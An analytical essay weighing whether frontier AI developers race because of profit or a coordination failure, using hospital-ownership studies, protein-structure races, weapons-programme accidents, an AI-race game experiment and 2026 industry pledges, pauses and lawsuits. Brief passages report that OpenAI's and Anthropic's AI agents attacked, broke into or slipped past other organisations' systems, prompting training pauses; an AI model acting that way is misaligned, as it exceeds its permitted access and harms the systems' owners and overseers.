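A more useful conversion would happen at short notice and for a reason unrelated to AI. Suppose a new tax law led the sole owner of a frontier company to give all of its shares to a charity within a month, along with enough money to keep the same staff, salaries and chips. The company's employees would own no shares before or after. If the company then tested its models for longer and stopped bringing releases forward when rivals launched theirs, that would be good evidence that its owner had been making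 it race. If its behaviour hardly changed, that would cast doubt on the firm-level profit explanation, at least for that company.

Researchers would also need to know what the rivals did. If the rivals slowed down because the converted company had become less threatening, the company's own later slowdown might be partly a response to theirs.

Musk's lawsuit could have produced something a little like this. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. If he had won, a judge would have imposed the change on a date OpenAI did not choose. But the employees had known about the lawsuit since 2024, and OpenAI would probably have lost its investors and much of its funding. If it had then slowed down, we couldn't tell whether it lacked the motive to hurry or the money to do so.

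Even one good conversion might not be enough to show an effect, because the time between models varies for many reasons. Suppose the gaps between a developer's major releases have a standard deviation of about four months, and a conversion shortens the average gap by three months. Researchers would need about 28 gaps before the conversion and 28 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. OpenAI has announced six numbered generations of its GPT models in eight years, and only two of them came before March 2019. Pooling many converted developers would help, but no other frontier developer has gone from nonprofit to company.

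## Evidence from hospitals, science, weapons programmes and experiments

No two AI rivals differ only in who owns them, but other fields offer more useful comparisons. For-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals have operated alongside each other in American cities for decades, biologists race each other to publish, and governments have rushed weapons programmes that had no shareholders. Most of these cases provide evidence about the effects of either ownership or rivalry, but not both.

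### One payment, three kinds of hospital

In 1990 California started a programme that paid extra to hospitals with many poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used the programme to compare how for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals respond to financial incentives. All three faced the same new payment schedule at the same time, so the comparison is less confounded than most.

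A hospital's payment depended on the share of its costs that came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Hospitals below 25 per cent received only the ordinary fee for Medicaid patients. Those at or above 25 per cent received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. An average hospital just under the threshold could gain about $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients.

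Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals responded similarly to new daily payments for Medicaid patients. Both drew the most profitable poor patients away from public hospitals and continued to avoid the unprofitable ones. Within five years the public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from over 42 per cent to 29 per cent, while their share of uninsured patients, who brought in no daily payment, rose from 38 per cent to 48 per cent. The private hospitals mostly added the new money to their financial assets, and the nonprofits spent no more of it on better care for the poor than the for-profits did.

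Public hospitals hardly responded to the new payments, which Duggan attributes to how they were funded rather than to public spirit. For every $100 a public hospital received from the programme, the local government cut the hospital's subsidy by $100 on average, so its managers had nothing to gain by competing for patients.

So the nonprofit hospitals pursued revenue about as strongly as the for-profit ones, which the nondistribution constraint does nothing to prevent. This isn't evidence of racing, because Duggan measured which patients the hospitals admitted, not whether they hurried or what they would have done without rivals. But it suggests that a nonprofit AI developer that hurries may be doing so for revenue, so its haste doesn't rule out money as a cause. The result is also some evidence against the narrow form of the firm-level profit explanation, because having owners to pay made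 no visible difference to how the hospitals responded.

The evidence from public hospitals suggests checking whether a state AI laboratory keeps what it earns. If a laboratory takes in $100 million from customers and its grant is then cut by $100 million, it has no financial reason to hurry. A laboratory with the same legal form and the same minister would have a strong financial reason to hurry if it could keep the money.

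The hospital evidence applies better to some nonprofit AI developers than to others. Duggan notes that nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits, and rely largely on fees. They are therefore much more like a developer with paying customers, such as the company under the OpenAI Foundation, than like EleutherAI with its volunteers or Ai2 with its grants.

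Other studies do find a difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz studied more than 30 medical services in urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals specialise according to how profitable the services are. She thought the hospitals' different goals explained this better than their different costs of capital. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found that rural nonprofits were more likely than rural for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and that they responded less to changes in a service's profitability. This difference is an added effect of profit, and it seems to contradict Duggan.

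Both findings could be right. Duggan studied a sudden and very large reward for admitting particular patients, and even a manager with only a mild interest in money might take $3 million. Horwitz studied decisions about which services to run, where a hospital's mission can have more influence. If AI developers are similar, ownership might matter little when a huge contract is on offer and more in ordinary decisions, such as whether to keep funding a safety team that brings in no revenue.

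### For-profit neighbours

Another possible reason Duggan's nonprofits behaved like companies is that they had for-profit competitors nearby. For example, a nonprofit hospital might earn $5 million a year from heart surgery and lose $5 million on emergency psychiatric care, which it offers because people need it. If a for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes two-fifths of the heart patients, the nonprofit earns only $3 million from surgery and is $2 million short. It can cut back its psychiatric care or add another profitable service. Either change makes it look more like the for-profit hospital, even though its managers' goals haven't changed.

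This distortion, which also affected the two bakeries, is called interference, and researchers have measured it in hospitals. Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, found that the services a nonprofit hospital offers vary systematically with the mix of owners around it. The working paper behind the article, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007), found that nonprofits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones where for-profits were relatively common. Public hospitals showed a similar but weaker pattern. For-profit hospitals showed no systematic pattern, so the influence seems to have run mainly from for-profits to the other hospitals.

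The direction of the change also suggests what the nonprofits wanted. If they had cared about the whole community, they should have offered more unprofitable care where for-profits neglected it, but they offered less. If they had secretly been run for their doctors' benefit, they would already have been chasing profit and shouldn't have changed at all. Horwitz and Nichols think the results best fit hospitals that want to provide as much care as possible themselves but have to break even. Many AI researchers would recognise that attitude. A laboratory whose staff mainly want to build things, and need money to do it, will move towards work that brings in money.

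Some invented figures show how much of the effect of owners this can hide:

| Hospitals | Share offering a profitable service |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits with no for-profit neighbours | 50% |
| Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours | 58% |
| For-profits | 62% |

Comparing the two kinds of hospital in a city where both are common would show a gap of four percentage points, but the gap between a for-profit and a nonprofit without for-profit competitors is 12 points. Comparing OpenAI before 2019 with Google, or Ai2 with Microsoft, is like the first comparison, because the nonprofit already works alongside for-profit developers.

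The hospital researchers could avoid the problem because some places have few for-profit hospitals. Nobody can do the same for AI, since every developer in the world competes in roughly the same market. We know from hospitals that interference can be large enough to measure, but we can't assume the effect is the same size in AI.

Even the hospital evidence is observational. Companies choose where to open hospitals, and they may choose places where profitable services would have grown anyway. Horwitz and Nichols tried several definitions of a market with many for-profits, including some that classified each hospital by its surroundings in the first year of the study. The results were similar each time, so the choice of location is less likely to explain them. Their rural study, of hospitals outside metropolitan areas from 1988 to 2005, found the same influence of for-profit neighbours.

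Companies can influence nonprofits for the better. Kessler and McClellan, in *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity*, studied elderly patients with new heart attacks between 1985 and 1996. Areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4 per cent less than areas without them, and their patients did virtually as well. Some of what a nonprofit gives up under pressure from a company is waste. A nonprofit AI laboratory that speeds up under competition from a company might be skipping safety tests, or it might be cutting waste such as unnecessary meetings.

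### Biologists in a hurry

We can learn about money and ownership from the hospitals, but very little about speed. The best evidence on speed comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first scientist to publish a protein's shape gets most of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost such a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations.

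Hill and Stein (2025) asked in *Race to the Bottom* whether the fear of losing makes scientists do worse work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers worldwide deposit the protein structures they solve. The archive has two features that AI lacks. It records when each team collected its data and when the team deposited its result. It also scores every structure on technical measures of quality that researchers can't easily manipulate, such as how fine the detail is and how well the proposed shape fits the data.

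Hill and Stein ranked about 20,000 protein structures by predicted citations, using only what was known about each protein beforehand. The more important proteins, near the top of the ranking, were about 60 per cent more likely than those near the bottom to have rival teams working on them at the same time. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, when a structure typically took 1.8 years, and the structures' quality scores were about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

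Important proteins might simply be harder to solve well. Controlling for the size and complexity of the protein reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. Careless scientists might also be drawn to famous proteins, but the gap in quality remained, somewhat smaller, when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher. (The gap in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.)

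The best check in *Race to the Bottom* uses scientists who have less reason to race. Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of protein structures to make later ones easier to find. They publish papers on only about a fifth of the structures they deposit, compared with over four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less credit to lose. The next table, calculated from the paper's regression results, shows how each group's work differed between important and unimportant proteins.

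| Scientists | Difference in time | Difference in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months less | 0.65 lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months more | 0.26 lower |
| Gap between the two | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

If important proteins are harder to solve, that should affect both groups equally, so the last row is an estimate of what competition adds. The genomics groups take about seven months from data to deposit. The others take about 20, mainly because they wait until they have a paper ready. The genomics groups are faster but apparently race less, so average speed alone would have been misleading. That is a good reason not to judge AI developers by how often they release models.

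Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, which comes closer than anything else here to the definition of racing. They asked active structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A randomly chosen group read that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that another team was working on something very similar, and the rest read that the chance was over 90 per cent. Among the 309 who replied in full, those told a rival was unlikely said they would spend an average of 17 months finishing the project, compared with 11 months for those told a rival was likely. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six kinds of care. The difference was between 5 and 10 per cent for the more substantial steps, which were repeating the main experiment and running further ones.

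The six-month difference between those two answers counts as racing in the strict sense. The answers are only statements of intent, and about nine in ten of the scientists invited didn't complete the survey. But Hill and Stein asked researchers in other fields the same questions, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and in every field the researchers said they would finish sooner if they had a rival.

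This is good evidence of racing without shareholders, but not of racing without private gain, because a scientist who publishes first is more likely to get grants, promotions and prizes. It also can't show whether profit adds anything, because Hill and Stein put university and company scientists in the same group, and their figures don't show whether the companies hurried more.

The genomics groups show that a change in rewards can slow scientists down without any change in who owns the laboratory. In Gan's terms, they work for a smaller prize. This fits the coordination-failure explanation fairly well, but a critic of profit could also argue from it that people behave better when they have little to win. The groups also differ from ordinary laboratories in more than their rewards. They study less popular proteins, and people who join a public cataloguing project may care less about fame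 to begin with.

The main lesson for AI developers is that credit alone can make people rush, and that they rush most where the stakes are highest. The effect is unlikely to be the same size in AI, because a team that loses a race to solve a protein still gets most of the citations it would have had, whereas AI developers may expect the winner to take far more. An AI catastrophe also could not be repaired by repeating the work, as much of the damage to protein research was. Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the quality lost on proteins, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

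### Two accidents in state weapons programmes

Weapons programmes have larger stakes and no investors, and in the argument over Lovely's article Grunewald used the Soviet ones to show that racing doesn't need capitalists. People who make this argument often have two accidents in mind, one in Britain and one in the Soviet Union. Factories with no rivals also have accidents, so an accident alone doesn't prove there was a race, and we have to ask what part haste played in each.

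Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. In October 1957 one of them caught fire and burned for days, spreading radioactive iodine over the countryside. The government stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates put the number of cancers caused by the fire at a couple of hundred.

Haste was part of the background. The British government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban such tests, and it wanted to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. To supply the bomb programme, the staff at Windscale were using the reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen, which was a use its designers had not planned for. When people expect a limit that will apply to everyone, they may therefore hurry to act before it takes effect, and future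 limits on AI could lead to the same behaviour.

The immediate cause was a mistake during a routine procedure. Graphite in a reactor of this kind stores energy, and the operators had to release it from time to time by letting the reactor heat up. This time they thought the release had stalled and heated the reactor again. An official inquiry under the physicist William Penney concluded that they had done this too soon and too fast, and that their instruments were inadequate. The operators may have been under pressure, but misreading a reactor's temperature is not necessarily a result of racing the Soviet Union. The programme had also taken at least one costly precaution. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys, which some of his colleagues thought a waste of money, and they caught much of the radioactive dust.

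In April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

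The best-known account of what went wrong comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States. He says a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note, but the supervisor didn't copy the note into the logbook. The next shift then started the machines without a filter. Alibek wasn't there, and he dates the accident a few days earlier than Meselson's evidence indicates. If he is broadly right, the cause was a careless handover at a busy plant. A demanding production schedule makes such mistakes more likely, but there is no good evidence that anyone skipped the filter to save time.

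It is also doubtful that the Soviet Union was racing at all in its programme. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and both countries had signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Perhaps its leaders believed the Americans were cheating, which would make this a race against an imaginary rival, like the one Tan's model allows. Or perhaps they wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. The treaty had no inspections, so it wasn't a common limit that anyone could check, and neither side could have proved that it was complying.

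Both programmes nonetheless show that a state can accept serious danger to its own citizens without having shareholders, which refutes the claim that only profit makes organisations reckless. They do not show how much recklessness profit would have added, because no company was making anthrax bombs that could be compared with them.

The British and Soviet cases are weaker evidence against the system-level explanation, because Britain had a capitalist economy, even though a state body ran Windscale, and the Soviet Union's main rival was capitalist. A rivalry between two communist states would be a better test. The Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons when they fought on their border in 1969, but each was also arming against the United States.

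A bomb is valuable almost entirely because of enemies. Without the Soviet Union, Britain would have had little reason to build one quickly, or at all. An AI model that designs drugs or writes software would be worth having even without rivals, so other motives, including profit, would remain. Arms races are therefore evidence that governments race, which matters for state AI laboratories with military aims, but generalising from them will tend to overstate how much of the hurry in AI comes from rivalry.

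### A race for points

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who has a rival and what the prize is. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

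Unsafe choices carried a risk only for players who won or tied. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Playing unsafe in only half the rounds halved that risk.

We can work out from the rules what each player could expect to earn in an average game of nine rounds if both made the same choice every round.

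| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent there is no trap, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 per cent, both players would do much better by staying safe, and each should do so if it trusts the other to be safe. If it expects the other to be unsafe, it should be unsafe too, because it would get 27 points instead of five. This resembles the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

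Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, announcing them before collecting the data so that they could not choose their predictions afterwards. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. But taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices, and people made them equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. They did so more often at 10 per cent, a version the researchers added later.

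The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression, if the opponent had just done so. In the preregistered model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So people probably are more likely to play unsafe after an opponent does, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

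The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices mainly when both players had just played safe, and even then the result was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After playing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely than those behind to play unsafe again. Unsafe play also puts people ahead, so habitual risk-takers may account for some of this pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these regressions don't isolate cause and effect.

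The experiment can't show whether people race without profit, because the players stood to gain privately. They had no shareholders, but they earned points for themselves and the researchers paid them for taking part. The experiment also can't show whether profit adds to racing, because its three versions differed only in risk, and nobody played for a charity or for nothing. Every player had a rival, so we don't know how many unsafe choices players made to beat their rival and how many they made for the extra points that unsafe development earned in every round.

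The tendency to copy a rival's last unsafe move might carry over to AI. If developers behave the same way, one company's decision to skip a test could spread to others, including a nonprofit, and a visible act of caution might spread too. But the players were individuals told to act as companies, in a game that usually lasted about ten rounds, and a board with lawyers and a reputation to protect may react differently. In the game, a player who lost the race was also safe from disaster, and at 90 per cent risk could do better by letting a reckless opponent win, whereas the AI catastrophe people worry about would harm the losers too.

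## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Evidence can decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Five kinds of observation about AI developers would meet that standard, and at least a little evidence of most kinds appeared in 2026.

### Test 1: a common limit that costs money

Suppose a law made every frontier developer wait three months before using a finished model to build the next one, and inspectors checked that they did. Each company would lose some revenue. If a coordination failure is the main cause of the race, we would expect companies to accept the law despite the loss. If profit is the main cause, we would expect them to fight the law or try to weaken it. If the system-level version of the profit explanation is right, the law would also weaken over time.

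The test depends on companies giving something up, because supporting a limit can cost them very little. Suppose a law imposing the limit would cost a company $5 billion, and the company's support raises the chance that it passes by one percentage point. The expected cost of that support is $50 million. If looking responsible earns the company goodwill worth $100 million, it profits from supporting the law even if it hopes the law will fail.

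Anthropic's promises in 2026 show why the explanations are hard to tell apart. In February it dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. A company that wants everyone to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone would replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one, but so would a company that has no wish to slow down and expects never to have to keep the conditional promise.

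In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Their statement matches the coordination-failure explanation almost word for word, and they are well placed to know about the pressure. But they gave up little by signing, and an employee can feel pressure from rivals without knowing how much of it comes from investors.

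Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right. Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

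The companies also had a legal reason not to agree on a pace. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action, even if unfounded, might deter laboratories from cooperating on safety. The lack of a binding agreement is therefore poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

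Some critics of profit call the request for a waiver a ruse (Hanley and Rao, 2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Companies with a broad exemption might agree on prices as well as safety, so a request that covered only the pace of research, with published terms, would be more convincing. Gan thinks his model supports treating agreements on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

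### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that companies should keep their models from hacking other systems. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

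The accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. In Gan's model, if audits led all three labs to raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the model then allows. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent. With the same safety work and a common rule on research, it would be about 4 per cent.

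A company could therefore sign the accord, honor it and still race for any reason, so the signatures hardly help with this test. The accord is typical of how companies manage these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such efforts are still voluntary.

### What companies gave up

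A developer gives up more by delaying its work than by signing a statement. OpenAI recorded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused work on its strongest models more widely. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents attacked or slipped past other systems. A developer without owners or rivals would probably also stop to fix that kind of problem, so these pauses are weak evidence of what makes OpenAI hurry the rest of the time.

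Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, by its own account, no incident caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could improve the model's security and its alignment with human intentions. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and related work, and over a hundred more were moving. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

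Both explanations have trouble accounting for this delay, since neither gives a company a reason to slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Perhaps he thinks the danger is now high enough for a leader to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

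Alternatively, Anthropic may have lost very little by the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is finished. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. A false statement in an S-1 can have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, even if outsiders can't tell what Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own short-term expense and sometimes doesn't. In other cases, he writes, circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

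Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. The coordination-failure explanation predicts such a gap, because a company that races only because its rivals do would accept a longer wait if they had to accept it too. But the cynical view that Amodei can safely ask for a long wait because Congress won't pass one also predicts it. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control, which is a principle rather than a limit on pace. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

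David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small models can't. If he is right, a company might accept a limit that costs it revenue because the limit costs its rivals more, and anyone relying on the test would mistake the company's greed for a wish to cooperate.

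This objection is stronger against audits than against a waiting period. An audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A waiting period would apply only at or near the frontier and give developers further behind time to catch up. If a clear leader spent money campaigning for the waiting period alone, that would be fairly good evidence of a coordination failure.

### Lobbying over state laws

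Political spending is better evidence than an essay, but it is mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). By contrast, Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed OpenAI's call for shared limits.

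Brockman's two positions may be consistent, since someone could want a single national limit and still object to fifty sets of state rules. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the profit explanation better, because the firm holds shares in many AI companies and builds no frontier model. But SB 53 doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a fight over laws like it mostly shows who wants to avoid paperwork and scrutiny.

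### Test 2: a rival appears or drops out

If a developer's pace changes when its rivals change but its owners stay the same, new ownership can't be the cause. The best-known example is Google's hurried release of Bard after ChatGPT, but it can't show whether rivalry or profit was the cause, because ChatGPT also threatened Google's income from search.

We could learn more if a rival dropped out. The remaining developers should then slow down and test for longer if rivalry is the main cause of the race, but keep hurrying if profit is the main cause, under either version of the profit explanation.

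Even if the coordination-failure explanation is right, the race may not slow dramatically every time a lab drops out. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28. But if each lab adds its own fixed danger, the threshold for accepting another month of delay falls only from 8.25 per cent to 7.5 under Gan's formula, so the remaining labs would have only a little more reason to wait.

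No frontier developer has failed so far, but some slowed down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, and Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run by late October. Google apparently kept going, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year, which gave each its own reason for caution, so we can't conclude that Anthropic slowed down because OpenAI had. Google had probably trained the models it released before anyone paused, so those releases don't show that it ignored its rivals. Testing time would be a better measure than release dates, because a company can decide within days to test a finished model for another month, while a training schedule takes much longer to change.

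A rival's exit can also speed up the remaining developers without making them race harder. They can hire its researchers and rent its computers, and may then finish sooner with the same amount of testing. Even an American laboratory that outlasted all its domestic rivals would still face Chinese competitors, whose models, by Amodei's estimate, are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the best American ones.

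### Test 3: investors push harder

The reverse test keeps the rivals the same and changes the pressure from investors. The firm-level profit explanation predicts that a developer will hurry more when its investors gain power or need their returns sooner. The coordination-failure explanation predicts no change. The system-level version predicts little change from pressure on one company, because the economy around that company stays the same.

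Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November seems a poor test of the firm-level explanation. Anthropic had decided to delay training before the listing and had warned investors about it in the S-1, so everyone who bought shares could have known. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. This timing made Anthropic seem to be slowing down after gaining many new shareholders, the opposite of what the firm-level explanation predicts.

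What happens in January will be more informative. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security and alignment. If Anthropic starts on time with that work plainly unfinished, the reason could be pressure from shareholders, but it could also be a new model from Google. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be the only outsiders who can say whether the work was finished.

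Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement and were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, early on the day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. But investors could already have read about the delay in October, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement.

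Share prices could be more useful for the first test. If Congress unexpectedly passed a waiting period and Anthropic's shares rose, investors would evidently think the law's protection was worth more to the company than its costs. Anthropic's support for the law would then be much weaker evidence of a coordination failure. If the shares fell sharply and Anthropic still supported the law, the case for a coordination failure would be much stronger.

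The date when a company's insiders can first sell their shares could serve as a test, because it is fixed and has nothing to do with AI. Employees and early investors usually have to wait after a listing, often for 180 days. If Anthropic's insiders had to wait that long, they could start selling in mid-May 2027. If releases at several companies clustered just before such dates, with shorter testing than usual, that would suggest that personal gain sets the schedule. Coordination failure would not explain that timing. OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing can't serve as a test, because it had financial reasons as well as the safety reasons Altman gave.

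### Test 4: reasons written down at the time

An internal message about one hurried decision can be better evidence than years of release dates, if the writer didn't yet know that outsiders would read it. But most reasons people give for hurrying involve both rivals and money, which makes it hard to tell the explanations apart.

| Reason for cutting a month of testing | Which explanation it supports |
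|---|---|
| A rival will publish first, though our model will earn nothing | Coordination failure |
| We need the revenue this quarter, though no rival has anything ready | Profit, firm level |
| Without a demonstration we can't raise money for next year's chips | Profit, system level |
| A rival will take our customers | All three about equally |

Real statements tend to resemble the last row. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, which doesn't settle whether the incentives or the race should come first. In a January essay, according to Quartz, he had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI the "trap". That description is close to the system-level profit explanation, but his later proposals fit the coordination-failure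 explanation.

OpenAI's early emails contain reasons of every kind in the table, but they are mostly about the laboratory's structure and budget. The test requires a record of who argued for what in a dated decision, such as whether to release a particular model before testers had finished.

Lawsuits may produce such records, but the companies have reasons to be selective about them. The defendants in the antitrust case over the slowdown benefit from documents that show each company deciding without regard to its rivals. In California's case against OpenAI, which alleges a culture of growth at the expense of safety, the company benefits from documents that show motives other than growth. A document that hurts the side that produced it deserves more weight, because that side probably didn't choose it to make a good impression. An example would be a message about cutting tests to meet a revenue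 target that OpenAI's lawyers had to hand over.

People also give reasons that their listeners will accept. In a laboratory with an idealistic mission, an employee who wants a valuable stake may argue that a less responsible rival will win unless the laboratory moves faster. An executive who really fears that rival may talk to investors only about market share. Researchers should therefore look for decisions where the motives conflict, such as whether to rush out a free model that would embarrass a rival but lose money.

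### Test 5: a nonprofit with nothing to gain

Early OpenAI can't show whether developers without owners race, because its leaders needed money and expected to receive shares. A proper test needs a nonprofit that can stay at the frontier without impressing donors, gives nobody a financial stake in its success and can never turn into a company. If such a laboratory still cut back on testing its models when a rival came close, that would be strong evidence against the firm-level profit explanation. If it held back while its rivals raced, that would count against the coordination-failure explanation, as long as its leaders cared about coming first. The system-level profit explanation predicts that the laboratory will race if it still has to compete with private companies for chips and staff.

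Nobody has seen a laboratory like this, because it would cost so much. Suppose a donor gave one $200 billion, about what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth in September 2026, and it spent $10 billion in its first year. If its spending then grew at the industry's rate, multiplying by 2.3 every year, it would need about $86 billion over three years and $208 billion over four. Unless the donation earned a good return, it would run out in about four years, and the laboratory would then need new donors. Only a government could promise to keep paying, but a government rich enough to do so usually has foreign rivals.

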